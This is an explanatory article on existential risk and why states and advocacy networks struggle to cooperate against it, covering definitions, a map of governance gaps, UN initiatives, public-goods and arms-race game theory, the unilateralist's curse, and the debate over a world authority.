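# International cooperation against existential risks, and why states and advocacy networks fail to coordinate

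## Existential risk and the bodies that work on it across borders

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered disease, a large asteroid impact and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Hardly any of these dangers would stop at a border, and no government can protect its people from all of them alone. States therefore cooperate through treaties, international agencies and informal meetings, while scientists and campaigners in many countries supply information and pressure. These efforts are very uneven, ranging from a treaty and an agency with hundreds of staff for chemical weapons to a few associations of volcanologists for super-volcanoes.

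### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present meaning. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The journal that published the paper was originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and much of the early work on existential risk came from transhumanists, who want people to use technology to extend human capacities far beyond their present limits.

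In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the definition to specify "premature" extinction and the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable" development. Under that wording, a civilisation that lasted for millions of years could still be an existential catastrophe if it had locked itself into a future hardly worth having. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined an existential risk more briefly in *The Precipice* (2020) as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explains that he did not mean to exclude animals, the environment or whatever might succeed *Homo sapiens*.

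These wordings may differ less than they seem. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several approaches. The narrowest counts only extinction. Others also count disasters that people survive, and measure them by lost value, lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability) or lost potential. She suggests, without claiming to prove it, that "potential" in its best sense is equivalent to expected value.

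A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to people across the world, whether or not humanity could recover. Some writers also set a minimum death toll. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) set it at a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. A pandemic that killed one person in ten and then ended would meet this threshold, and humanity could recover. An asteroid more than 10 km across, like the one that probably wiped out the dinosaurs, might kill everyone, so it is also an existential risk.

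The line between existential and lesser risks is hard to draw in practice. Nobody knows whether a collapse of civilisation would be permanent, especially while nuclear weapons exist, and Rhodes and Kemp treat global collapse as the lower bound of existential risk. Some critics object to the line itself. *Endgame Philosophy*, the opening chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom set the threshold unnecessarily high, which puts planetary-scale violence in a lesser category. Bostrom had partly anticipated this objection, writing that an endurable risk can still be horrible and unacceptable. The dispute matters less for the study of institutions, because the same treaties and agencies mostly have to deal with both kinds of risk.

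### Natural dangers and dangers that people create

Existential risk has three main natural sources. Bostrom estimates that an asteroid or comet at least 1 km across strikes Earth about once every 500,000 years, though it would probably have to be 3 to 10 km across to cause extinction. Super-volcanic eruptions, which could cool the climate and ruin harvests, occur about once every 17,000 years, according to Rhodes and Kemp. Bostrom left them off his list because he considered them too unlikely to cause human extinction. New diseases also emerge naturally, and travel, the food trade and crowded cities now spread them faster.

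Human activity has added to the natural existential risks. Nuclear war could kill through blast and fire, and then through famine if smoke blocked sunlight. Climate change could pass tipping points beyond which warming causes further warming. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is a possible remedy, but one country could deploy it over the objections of the rest. Genetic engineering could produce a pathogen worse than any natural one. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated animals and half of the vaccinated ones. Molecular nanotechnology, which headed Bostrom's list in 2002, might allow someone to release self-replicating machines the size of bacteria. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, might pursue a goal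 that its makers had specified badly. Bostrom's list also included unforeseen risks.

In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his book, Ord points out that humanity has lived with natural dangers for the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*. That limits how large they can be. If nature had carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction in every century, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about one in 500 million. The argument is somewhat weakened by the fact that only survivors can make it. But human-made dangers have no comparable record, since the oldest of them, the atomic bomb, dates from 1945.

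Bostrom also argued that people learned to manage fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, and that an existential catastrophe allows no second trial. International law has often grown by trial and error too. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925, after armies had used it in the First World War, and banned the hostile modification of the environment in 1976, after the United States had tried to use the weather as a weapon in Vietnam. Cooperation against existential risks has to come before the disaster that would usually prompt it.

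### Who does the work, and what they can do

Four kinds of actor work on existential risk across borders. Treaties, with the agencies that serve them, are the only kind that regularly creates legal duties. Their resources vary widely. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has around 500 staff, a yearly budget of about €70 million and an inspection system, according to Rhodes and Kemp, while the convention against biological weapons has a support unit of three people and no inspectors. Treaties also place no duties on states that don't join them. In 2010, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for a halt to most geoengineering, but their decision was non-binding, and the United States, one of the countries most likely to develop the technology, is not a member.

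Only states can bind states, even when a state has not agreed to a particular rule. The UN Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, as it did in 2004 with Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. But the Council consists of states, and the other members accepted its authority when they joined the UN. The ban on using poison gas and germ weapons applies even to governments that never signed it, because it has become customary law, which rests on what states generally do and accept as obligatory.

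Informal meetings and clubs of states, such as the G20, can bring together the few governments that matter most, and they can move faster because no parliament has to ratify what they issue. Rhodes and Kemp credit these groups' statements on climate change with shaping norms and building momentum. But a government can later drop a commitment made this way without legal consequences.

Scientific bodies study risks and warn of them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the evidence for climate negotiations, and the World Organization of Volcano Observatories links 80 observatories in 33 countries. Such networks provide nearly all the governance of super-volcano risk. They cannot order governments to act, they may depend on a single funder who can withdraw, and officials sometimes expect more certainty from them than the evidence allows.

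Advocacy networks press governments to act. They can put a subject on the agenda, embarrass a government that breaks its word and help draft a treaty, but they cannot sign one. For example, members of the World Court Project, a campaign against nuclear weapons, wanted the International Court of Justice to rule on whether such weapons were legal. Private citizens have no standing to request a ruling, so they had to persuade states to ask for one.

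Companies fit none of these descriptions well. Rhodes and Kemp count them among the actors in global governance and suggest that their influence may need moderating. In the case of AI, companies also build the technology in dispute.

### Pressure from abroad

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, two American political scientists, gave the standard account of advocacy networks in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998). They define a transnational advocacy network as the people and organisations who work internationally on an issue and have shared values, a common way of talking about it, and a dense exchange of information and services. Members may include campaign groups, foundations, churches, trade unions, journalists and sympathetic officials. Shared values distinguish these networks from scientific communities, whose members mainly share ideas about cause and effect, and from firms, which seek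 profit.

The best-known part of their account is the "boomerang pattern", in which a group that cannot get a hearing from its own government sends information to allies abroad. The allies lobby their own governments or an international organisation, which then press the first government. Argentina after the 1976 coup is a standard case. Relatives of people the security forces had abducted got little from the courts. They and local human rights groups passed names and testimony to Amnesty International and foreign officials. The United States cut military aid, and in 1979 the junta admitted inspectors from the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

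According to Keck and Sikkink, this works only when the target is vulnerable, either because it needs something from outside or because it cares about the gap between its promises and its conduct. Networks did best on issues involving bodily harm to vulnerable people, where a short, clear chain of causes led to someone responsible.

Existential risk fits these conditions badly. Its victims are mostly hypothetical, the chain of causes is long, and experts dispute several of its links. The governments that campaigners most need to persuade are also the most powerful, and few outsiders can put pressure on the United States or China by withholding aid. Campaigners can still shame these governments or appeal to commitments they have already made in writing. They can also bypass the most powerful states by organising the others, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons did when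 it helped to bring about the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

### A map of the gaps

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, tried to map the international governance of global catastrophic risks. The Global Challenges Foundation commissioned the survey and first published it in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Kemp and Rhodes, 2019); the 2024 version is a chapter in an anthology. They took eight hazards, mostly from the foundation's list, and added two "drivers" that make societies more fragile, inequality and ecological collapse. For each hazard they mapped the "regime complex", the set of institutions that deal with one international issue, and noted what it covered and missed. They included expert networks, campaigns and two-party agreements as well as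 treaties. The maps are representative rather than exhaustive, and the size of each gap is the researchers' own judgement.

| Hazard | Law and institutions in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Many treaties, some not yet in force or without the nuclear-armed states; International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards | Response to the effects of a large war |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical weapons | Two weapons conventions; World Health Organization rules on outbreaks | Checks on biological weapons; national capacity to contain outbreaks |
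| Climate change | UN framework convention and Paris Agreement | Extreme warming and tipping points; fossil fuel extraction |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions; no treaty of its own | Binding rules on research and deployment |
| AI | Expert and civil society work; no effective treaty on its catastrophic uses | Human-level AI, autonomous weapons, cyberwarfare |
| Asteroid impact | A UN committee and expert groups; good detection and warning | Preparation for an impact |
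| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists | A body with a mandate; common alert levels |
| Unknown risks | Scattered foresight exercises | Almost everything |

Parts of the table are now out of date. Covid-19 arrived within months of the survey, and World Health Organization members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Governments have since held a series of summits on AI, and the UN has set up a scientific panel on the subject.

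The amount of law on a risk is a poor guide to how well people are protected from it. Climate change had a framework convention, a scientific panel, funds and many supporting bodies, yet Rhodes and Kemp cited projections of 2.0 to 4.9 °C of warming by 2100. Asteroids had little law but fairly good arrangements. Even less was in place for super-volcanoes, although their eruptions are far more frequent than globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. Part of the reason is surely that space agencies can hope to deflect an asteroid, whereas nobody can stop an eruption.

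The clearest success in the survey is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which addresses one of the drivers, ecological collapse. Its members restrict trade in ozone-depleting substances with states outside it, which puts those states at a disadvantage, and the protocol also has an enforcement mechanism. Use of the substances has fallen and the ozone hole has begun to shrink. Most of the other arrangements lack such measures. Rhodes and Kemp conclude that these arrangements have largely failed to deal with the collective action problem, in which each state gains by leaving the burden to others. They also found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response.

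They propose five steps:

1. Identify policies and legal instruments that would reduce several risks at once.
2. Study how drivers such as inequality interact with hazards, and where the tipping points lie.
3. Explore "tail risk treaties", under which states would agree in advance to step up action sharply once early warning signs of a catastrophe appeared.
4. Examine where work on one risk helps or hinders work on another, with a UN-wide coordinating body as a possible remedy for conflicts.
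5. Build up the UN's capacity for foresight and oversight.

Most of this is work for researchers and UN officials. The tail risk treaty is the boldest idea, since governments would commit themselves before they know who will bear the burden. They would still have to agree on what counts as a warning sign, and a state unhappy with its obligations could dispute whether one had appeared. Rhodes and Kemp acknowledge that they cannot rank the gaps for individual risks, but they favour better general preparedness, which would help against several dangers at once.

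### The United Nations takes up the idea

When Rhodes and Kemp wrote, the UN had little suited to existential risks. Its disaster office worked mainly on natural hazards short of a global catastrophe, and a push in 2012 for an ombudsman for future generations had failed. The UN's language changed after Covid-19. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a regular report on global risks, a Futures Lab, an envoy for future generations and an Emergency Platform, which the UN would convene in response to complex global crises. He also wrote that "international cooperation is more needed than ever but also harder to achieve".

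People who worked on existential risk noticed the UN's interest in the subject. In *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)*, written for the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, finm and ab (2021) called that interest unexpectedly strong. They pointed out that Guterres had used the term "existential risk" itself.

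The Summit of the Future, which Guterres had also proposed, met in New York in September 2024. Its main product was the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024), with a Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations as annexes. In the pact's second paragraph, heads of state and government say they face "rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". They add that the challenges far exceed the capacity of any single state, and they commit to 56 actions.

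The United Nations' *Pact for the Future document* (2024) describes the Pact as the most wide-ranging international agreement in decades. It covers subjects from hunger and tax to war and digital technology, but it is a General Assembly resolution and does not bind states as a treaty does. The United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024) records the Assembly's president telling delegates that the texts embodied compromise on all sides. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024) notes that many speakers called the multilateral system broken but conceded that the UN had no conceivable replacement.

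The leaders promised to carry out the actions through the relevant intergovernmental processes "where they exist". For several of the hazards on Rhodes and Kemp's map, such as super-volcanoes and solar geoengineering, hardly any such process existed. Heads of state and government are to review progress at the start of the Assembly's eighty-third session, in September 2028.

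## Why states and campaigners fail to act together

Safety from existential risk is a global public good, which means that one person benefiting from it leaves no less for anyone else and that nobody can be excluded from it. If one country paid to remove the danger of an engineered pandemic, people everywhere would be safer, including those whose governments had paid nothing. Each government is therefore tempted to free ride by letting the others pay, and the work is left undone or only partly done.

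A state can force its own citizens to contribute to a shared good such as defence. It taxes them to pay for an army and can jail those who dodge the draft. The economist Scott Barrett, in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that no international body has such powers. The UN, for instance, cannot tax. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must find it worth keeping without a higher authority to compel it.

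Most of the people who would benefit from reducing existential risk are also not yet born. Bostrom estimates in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future human lives. The eight billion people alive today are less than a millionth of that, so even a world state that acted for all of them would capture only a tiny fraction of the benefit. Future people might gladly pay their ancestors to be more careful, but they have no way to do so.

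That argument is a limited guide to public spending. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* points out that many people do not regard the absence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss, and that the argument could justify far heavier sacrifices than voters would accept. But governments neglect prevention even where it would benefit living people. The political scientist Daniel Drezner notes that leaders can win credit for responding to a crisis but hardly ever for preventing one, because voters seldom think about disasters that didn't happen.

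### Weakest links and best shots

The damage from free riding depends on how separate efforts combine. In the standard case they add up, as cuts in greenhouse gas emissions do. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer also described weakest-link problems, in which the least careful participant determines everyone's safety, and best-shot problems, in which one sufficiently strong effort is enough for everyone.

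Suppose ten states must all keep a dangerous pathogen secure, and each has a 0.95 chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 0.60. If one state's chance drops to 0.5, the chance that all succeed falls to about 0.32, and even perfect performance by the other nine could raise it only to 0.5. Now suppose ten states each try to develop a vaccine, each has a 0.2 chance of success, and only one vaccine is needed. The chance of at least one success is 1 minus 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 0.89. Extra money may be best spent on strengthening a single programme, since raising one state's chance from 0.2 to 0.6 lifts the total to about 0.95.

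Both calculations assume that the states' failures are independent. If all ten vaccine programmes relied on the same mistaken theory, having ten of them would help much less.

Barrett extended the scheme in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces Barrett's table of five types, which is shortened here.

| Type | What supply depends on | Examples | Is enforcement hard? |
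|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best single or joint effort | Asteroid defence, new knowledge | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest individual effort | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Climate change, the ozone layer | Yes |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, test bans | Yes |
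| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for measuring time | No |

The types overlap. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* treats biological weapons research as a weakest-link problem, because one country's programme could endanger everybody, whereas Barrett lists bans on biotechnology research under mutual restraint. The labels matter because they suggest different remedies. A country that cannot afford proper locks for its laboratories will probably accept money and training. That help would not stop a country that wants a biological weapon, so other countries have to change its mind or its incentives.

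Best-shot goods look easy to supply on Barrett's account, because he expects a country to supply one alone if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost. The United States met that condition for polio vaccine. For many tropical diseases, whose victims are mostly poor, no rich country meets it, so research depends on aid or a joint effort. Countries sometimes manage a joint effort, as European governments did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN under a 1953 treaty. Among existential risks, asteroid deflection is the usual example of a best-shot good.

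Hirshleifer's theory instead predicts that free riding is worst in best-shot problems and mildest in weakest-link ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with volunteers who contributed one after another, and the results strongly supported it. A player who shirks in a weakest-link problem suffers along with everyone else, and so has little to gain. In a best-shot problem, each player can hope that someone else will contribute.

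Differences between participants help reconcile the two accounts. When countries are similar, each has a reason to wait for another to provide a best-shot good, but a country that is far richer or more exposed than the rest may find waiting too risky. Inequality makes weakest-link goods harder to provide, because the optimistic result for them assumes that every participant values safety and can pay for it. Some states are too poor or at war, and others would accept a global danger for a military advantage.

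### When restraint pays

Most human-made dangers are problems of mutual restraint, which take two easily confused forms. For example, two states might each choose between restraining a dangerous technology and racing to develop it. The numbers below are the value of each outcome to one state, and the other faces the same choice.

| Own choice | Other side restrains | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
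| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in the assurance problem | 3 | 2 |
| Race, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It scores 5 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and score 2 each, although they would have scored 4 each if both had held back. Trust does not solve the problem, because a state that is certain the other will hold back still does better by racing.

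In the assurance problem, each state would hold back from racing if it were confident that the other would too. Suppose holding back is worth 4 to a state if the other also holds back and 0 if the other races, while racing is worth 3 and 2 in those cases. If p is the probability that the other holds back, then holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better only if p is greater than 2/3. Two states that both want restraint can still end up racing if each thinks the other is only 60 per cent likely to hold back. They need evidence about each other, such as inspections, a record of kept promises or a visible first step.

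A state needs more confidence that the other will show restraint when being left behind would do it more harm. If restraining alone were worth −10 instead of 0, the state would need to be more than 92 per cent sure that the other would also restrain itself. Governments that believe a rival's lead could destroy them are in roughly this position, so ordinary doubts are enough to start a race.

A penalty can turn the prisoner's dilemma into the assurance problem, for example if sanctions cut a state's payoff for racing alone from 5 to 3. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked this way. They took effect once enough countries had signed, and each new member made it costlier to stay outside. Anomaly (2009), in his review of *Why Cooperate?*, reports Barrett's view that this dealt with both free riding and the need for assurance. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, set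 limits for only the 38 richest countries, which left more than 150 others able to free ride and gave the 38 little confidence that their efforts would be enough. Anomaly thinks this explanation is plausible but incomplete. Ozone-depleting chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not, so fewer countries might have joined Kyoto if it had included Montreal's sanctions.

Penalties are also hard to arrange. In a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett argues that a threat must be severe enough to deter and credible, meaning that the countries making it would be better off carrying it out. Two countries that share a polluted lake can make such threats, because each has good reason to stop cleaning up if the other stops. With many countries, punishing one defector by abandoning the common effort hurts all the countries doing the punishing. When the United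 States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the others went ahead without it.

In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2016), Barrett found that states struggle to enforce cooperation but coordinate their actions fairly easily. This suggests looking for agreements that each party will want to keep once most others have joined. *Earth stewardship* applies this to the climate, where nations would be less tempted to defect if each preferred to do its part provided that most others did.

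Repetition is the other classic solution. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, a forum post by a doctoral student in international relations, summarises the main theories for people who work on these risks. Liberal institutionalists hold that states which deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, for example by tying an arms agreement to trade, so that a broken promise on missiles brings higher tariffs. Realists are more pessimistic because they think states also care about relative gains, or how they do compared with their rivals. If each state in the assurance problem above adds half of its lead over the other to its own payoff, the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 4.5, which beats the 4 from mutual restraint. The assurance problem then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, although the technology has not changed. Constructivists, a third school, reply that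 rivalry itself depends on ideas and can weaken as norms change.

Repeated interaction helps states cooperate, but it helps less with existential risks. States can use tit-for-tat to punish small violations, but nobody could retaliate for one that led to human extinction.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The two-state games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) lets the competitors choose how many precautions to give up. The model concerns the first very powerful AI, and people often cite it with the rivalry between the United States and China in mind, but it would fit any technology with a large prize for coming first.

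In the model, n teams compete to build AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

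In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which grows with more teams and with more enmity.

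Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
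| 5 teams, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because weak teams are the ones that take chances and they are less likely to win against more competitors. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 0.047 with two teams and 0.040 with five.

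Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A leader with a close rival therefore cuts corners, whereas a leader that knows no one's capability behaves like an average team. However, if enmity is low and risk-taking matters a great deal, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

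Information helps in the assurance problem because a state needs to know whether the other side is keeping its promise, while the information that does harm in the race is how close a rival team is. But an inspector who visits a laboratory to check that a promise is being kept will probably also learn a good deal about the laboratory's progress. Armstrong and colleagues recognise a related difficulty, which is that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs.

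The result depends heavily on the assumption that safety precautions always slow a team down. One participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, suggested that developers might need some precautions just to make their systems work in the real world. Teams would keep those precautions even in a race. The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins the whole prize, that no regulator intervenes, and that every team understands the danger it is creating. Overconfident teams would do worse than those in the table. The numbers are therefore useful for comparing situations but are a poor guide to the actual probability of a disaster. Based on these numbers, Armstrong and colleagues propose merging teams, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and steering research towards methods in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

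### When the most optimistic actor decides

Actors can fail to coordinate even when they are not competing, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. Although all of them mean well, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the risk.

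Suppose that an action would do harm, that twenty actors can each take it alone, and that each has a 0.95 chance of judging it correctly. The chance that all twenty hold back is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 0.64. With a hundred actors, it would be over 0.99. These figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. If they all relied on the same report, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that any of them went ahead would be only 0.05.

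The paper suggests several remedies. The actors can pool their evidence and talk before anyone acts. Where they cannot talk, each can reason like a sensible bidder at an auction, who knows that the winner is often the person who has overestimated the prize. An actor who finds that nobody else has taken an apparently good step should suspect that the others have seen a reason not to take it. The actors can also defer to the group, for example by accepting a vote. Even requiring any two of the twenty to agree would reduce the chance of a mistake from 0.64 to about 0.26, and majority rule would reduce it to less than one in a billion.

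Deference can also block good actions. If each of the twenty had a veto and judged correctly 95 per cent of the time, they would block a beneficial step 64 per cent of the time. A whistle-blower who exposes a secret weapons programme is also a unilateralist, and under a rule of conformity that person would have to keep quiet if enough colleagues preferred silence. The case for deferring is strongest when the step cannot be undone, since a group that wrongly holds back can usually change its mind later. It is weaker when the members depend on the same employer or share an ideology, because their agreement is then little evidence of who is right.

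### Campaigners have the same difficulties

Advocacy networks face the same problem as governments, because a successful campaign is also a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a common interest will often fail to organise for it. If a treaty would make a million people safer, each of them benefits whether or not they campaigned for it, and one more volunteer will hardly change the outcome. Small groups do better because each member's share of the gain is larger and others notice who does not contribute. Olson thought large groups usually need "selective incentives", or benefits for members only. American doctors, for instance, got journals and help with malpractice claims from their professional association, which also lobbied for them.

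Many people campaign without any such reward, out of conviction or because they enjoy the company. Olson's theory has trouble explaining them, but it is better at explaining who funds the campaigns. Olson noted that a group may get what it needs if one member gains enough to bear the whole cost, the same condition Barrett set for a country supplying a best-shot good. A rich donor who cares intensely about human extinction can be that member. The groups that depend on that donor then have to compete for the money.

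*The NGO Scramble* (2002), by Alexander Cooley and James Ron, studies the effects of such competition on non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in aid work rather than campaigning, and argues that short contracts and competitive bidding can make well-meaning organisations behave badly. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, relief agencies worked in refugee camps around Goma, in what was then Zaire, where men responsible for the killing controlled much of the food. The agencies knew that aid was being diverted, and the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out in protest. But an agency that left gave up its funding and public profile, and others were ready to take its place, so none could stop the abuse alone. Cooley and Ron blame the contracts more than the people, which implies that donors could reduce the problem by offering longer grants and not punishing agencies that report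 failure.

A cause needs more than money. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), the political scientist Charli Carpenter argued that whether networks adopt a cause or ignore others that seem just as grave depends largely on a few large, well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. When one of these "gatekeepers" takes up an issue, smaller groups, donors and officials begin to treat it as serious. Roboticists and philosophers had been warning about autonomous weapons for several years before Human Rights Watch published a report on them in 2012, and an international campaign began the next year. By contrast, campaigners against the circumcision of baby boys never persuaded the main human rights organisations to adopt their cause.

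Carpenter found that gatekeepers consider not only the harm involved but also whether an issue fits their mandate, who else is working on it, and who is asking them to take it up. This is reasonable for an organisation with a reputation to protect, but it disadvantages existential risks, whose victims are mostly hypothetical. A cautious organisation may also stay away if the people warning about these risks hold other views it doesn't want to be associated with.

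Campaigners who cannot get past the gatekeepers may turn to more drastic methods, and moderates then have to worry about being associated with them. Researchers who study "radical flanks" examine whether this helps or hurts the moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines found in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) that outside funding for moderate black organisations in the United States grew as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. White donors apparently preferred to deal with the moderates. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested the effect of radical groups in two online experiments with 2,772 people, on the animal rights and climate movements. Radical tactics by one group made another group look more moderate and raised support for it, but a radical agenda alone did not.

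Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a London motorway in 2022, and found that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 per cent. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared mass non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found no general benefit from having an armed movement alongside them, and some evidence that violence reduced participation. These studies variously measure donations, opinions and the fall of governments. None of them tests whether a radical flank makes ministers more willing to accept an arms control treaty. It does seem clear that armed violence is much less likely to help than disruption, and that a movement cannot easily control how much disruption its groups cause. Any group can act without the others'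 consent, so the unilateralist's curse applies to tactics as well.

### The case for a world authority, and against it

All these difficulties arise among actors whom nobody can compel, so one proposed remedy is an authority that could compel them. Bostrom has made the best-known argument of this kind. In 2013, he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has not drawn a "black ball", an easily made technology that does enormous harm and against which no defence is feasible. Nuclear weapons could have been one, but they need fissile material that is rare and expensive to make. If they could have been built from ordinary household materials, a few murderous individuals could have destroyed city after city.

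Bostrom developed this into *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis, as quoted in Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defines that condition by three features. States have limited means of stopping crimes before they happen, the world has limited means of solving global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

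Besides weapons that terrorists could use, the hypothesis covers technologies that might reward whichever great power struck first, or that might, like fossil fuels, lead millions of people to do a little harm each. To stop small groups, Bostrom considers preventive policing thorough enough to intercept almost anyone who began to build such a weapon, and he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones. To stop states from racing or polluting, he proposes global governance strong enough to enforce agreements. He accepts that these powers could be abused and does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, but he argues that the possibility of such technologies counts in favour of having the powers.

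Before Bostrom's paper appeared, Craig Lerner, an American law professor, disputed the idea that a global threat automatically requires a global authority. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) reads the biblical story as a warning about people who survived one flood, united to protect themselves from the next, and were better off scattered. He argues that separate states can try different solutions, provide a backup when one of them fails, and compete for the glory of succeeding, and that their governments answer to citizens more directly than any loose "governance structure" would. He thinks a global sovereign with modern technology and "a crusading faith to save Mankind" would be more dangerous to humanity's future than a world of nation-states.

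Other critics have expanded on the last point. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past tyrannies, because it would have no foreign rivals to outperform it and dissidents would have nowhere to flee. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Christopher Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) warned that appeals to humanity's survival can be used to justify a dangerous concentration of power. Ćirković adds that repression may enlarge the group that Bostrom fears. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the physicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence for a causal claim, but the mechanism is plausible enough to count as a risk of mass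 surveillance.

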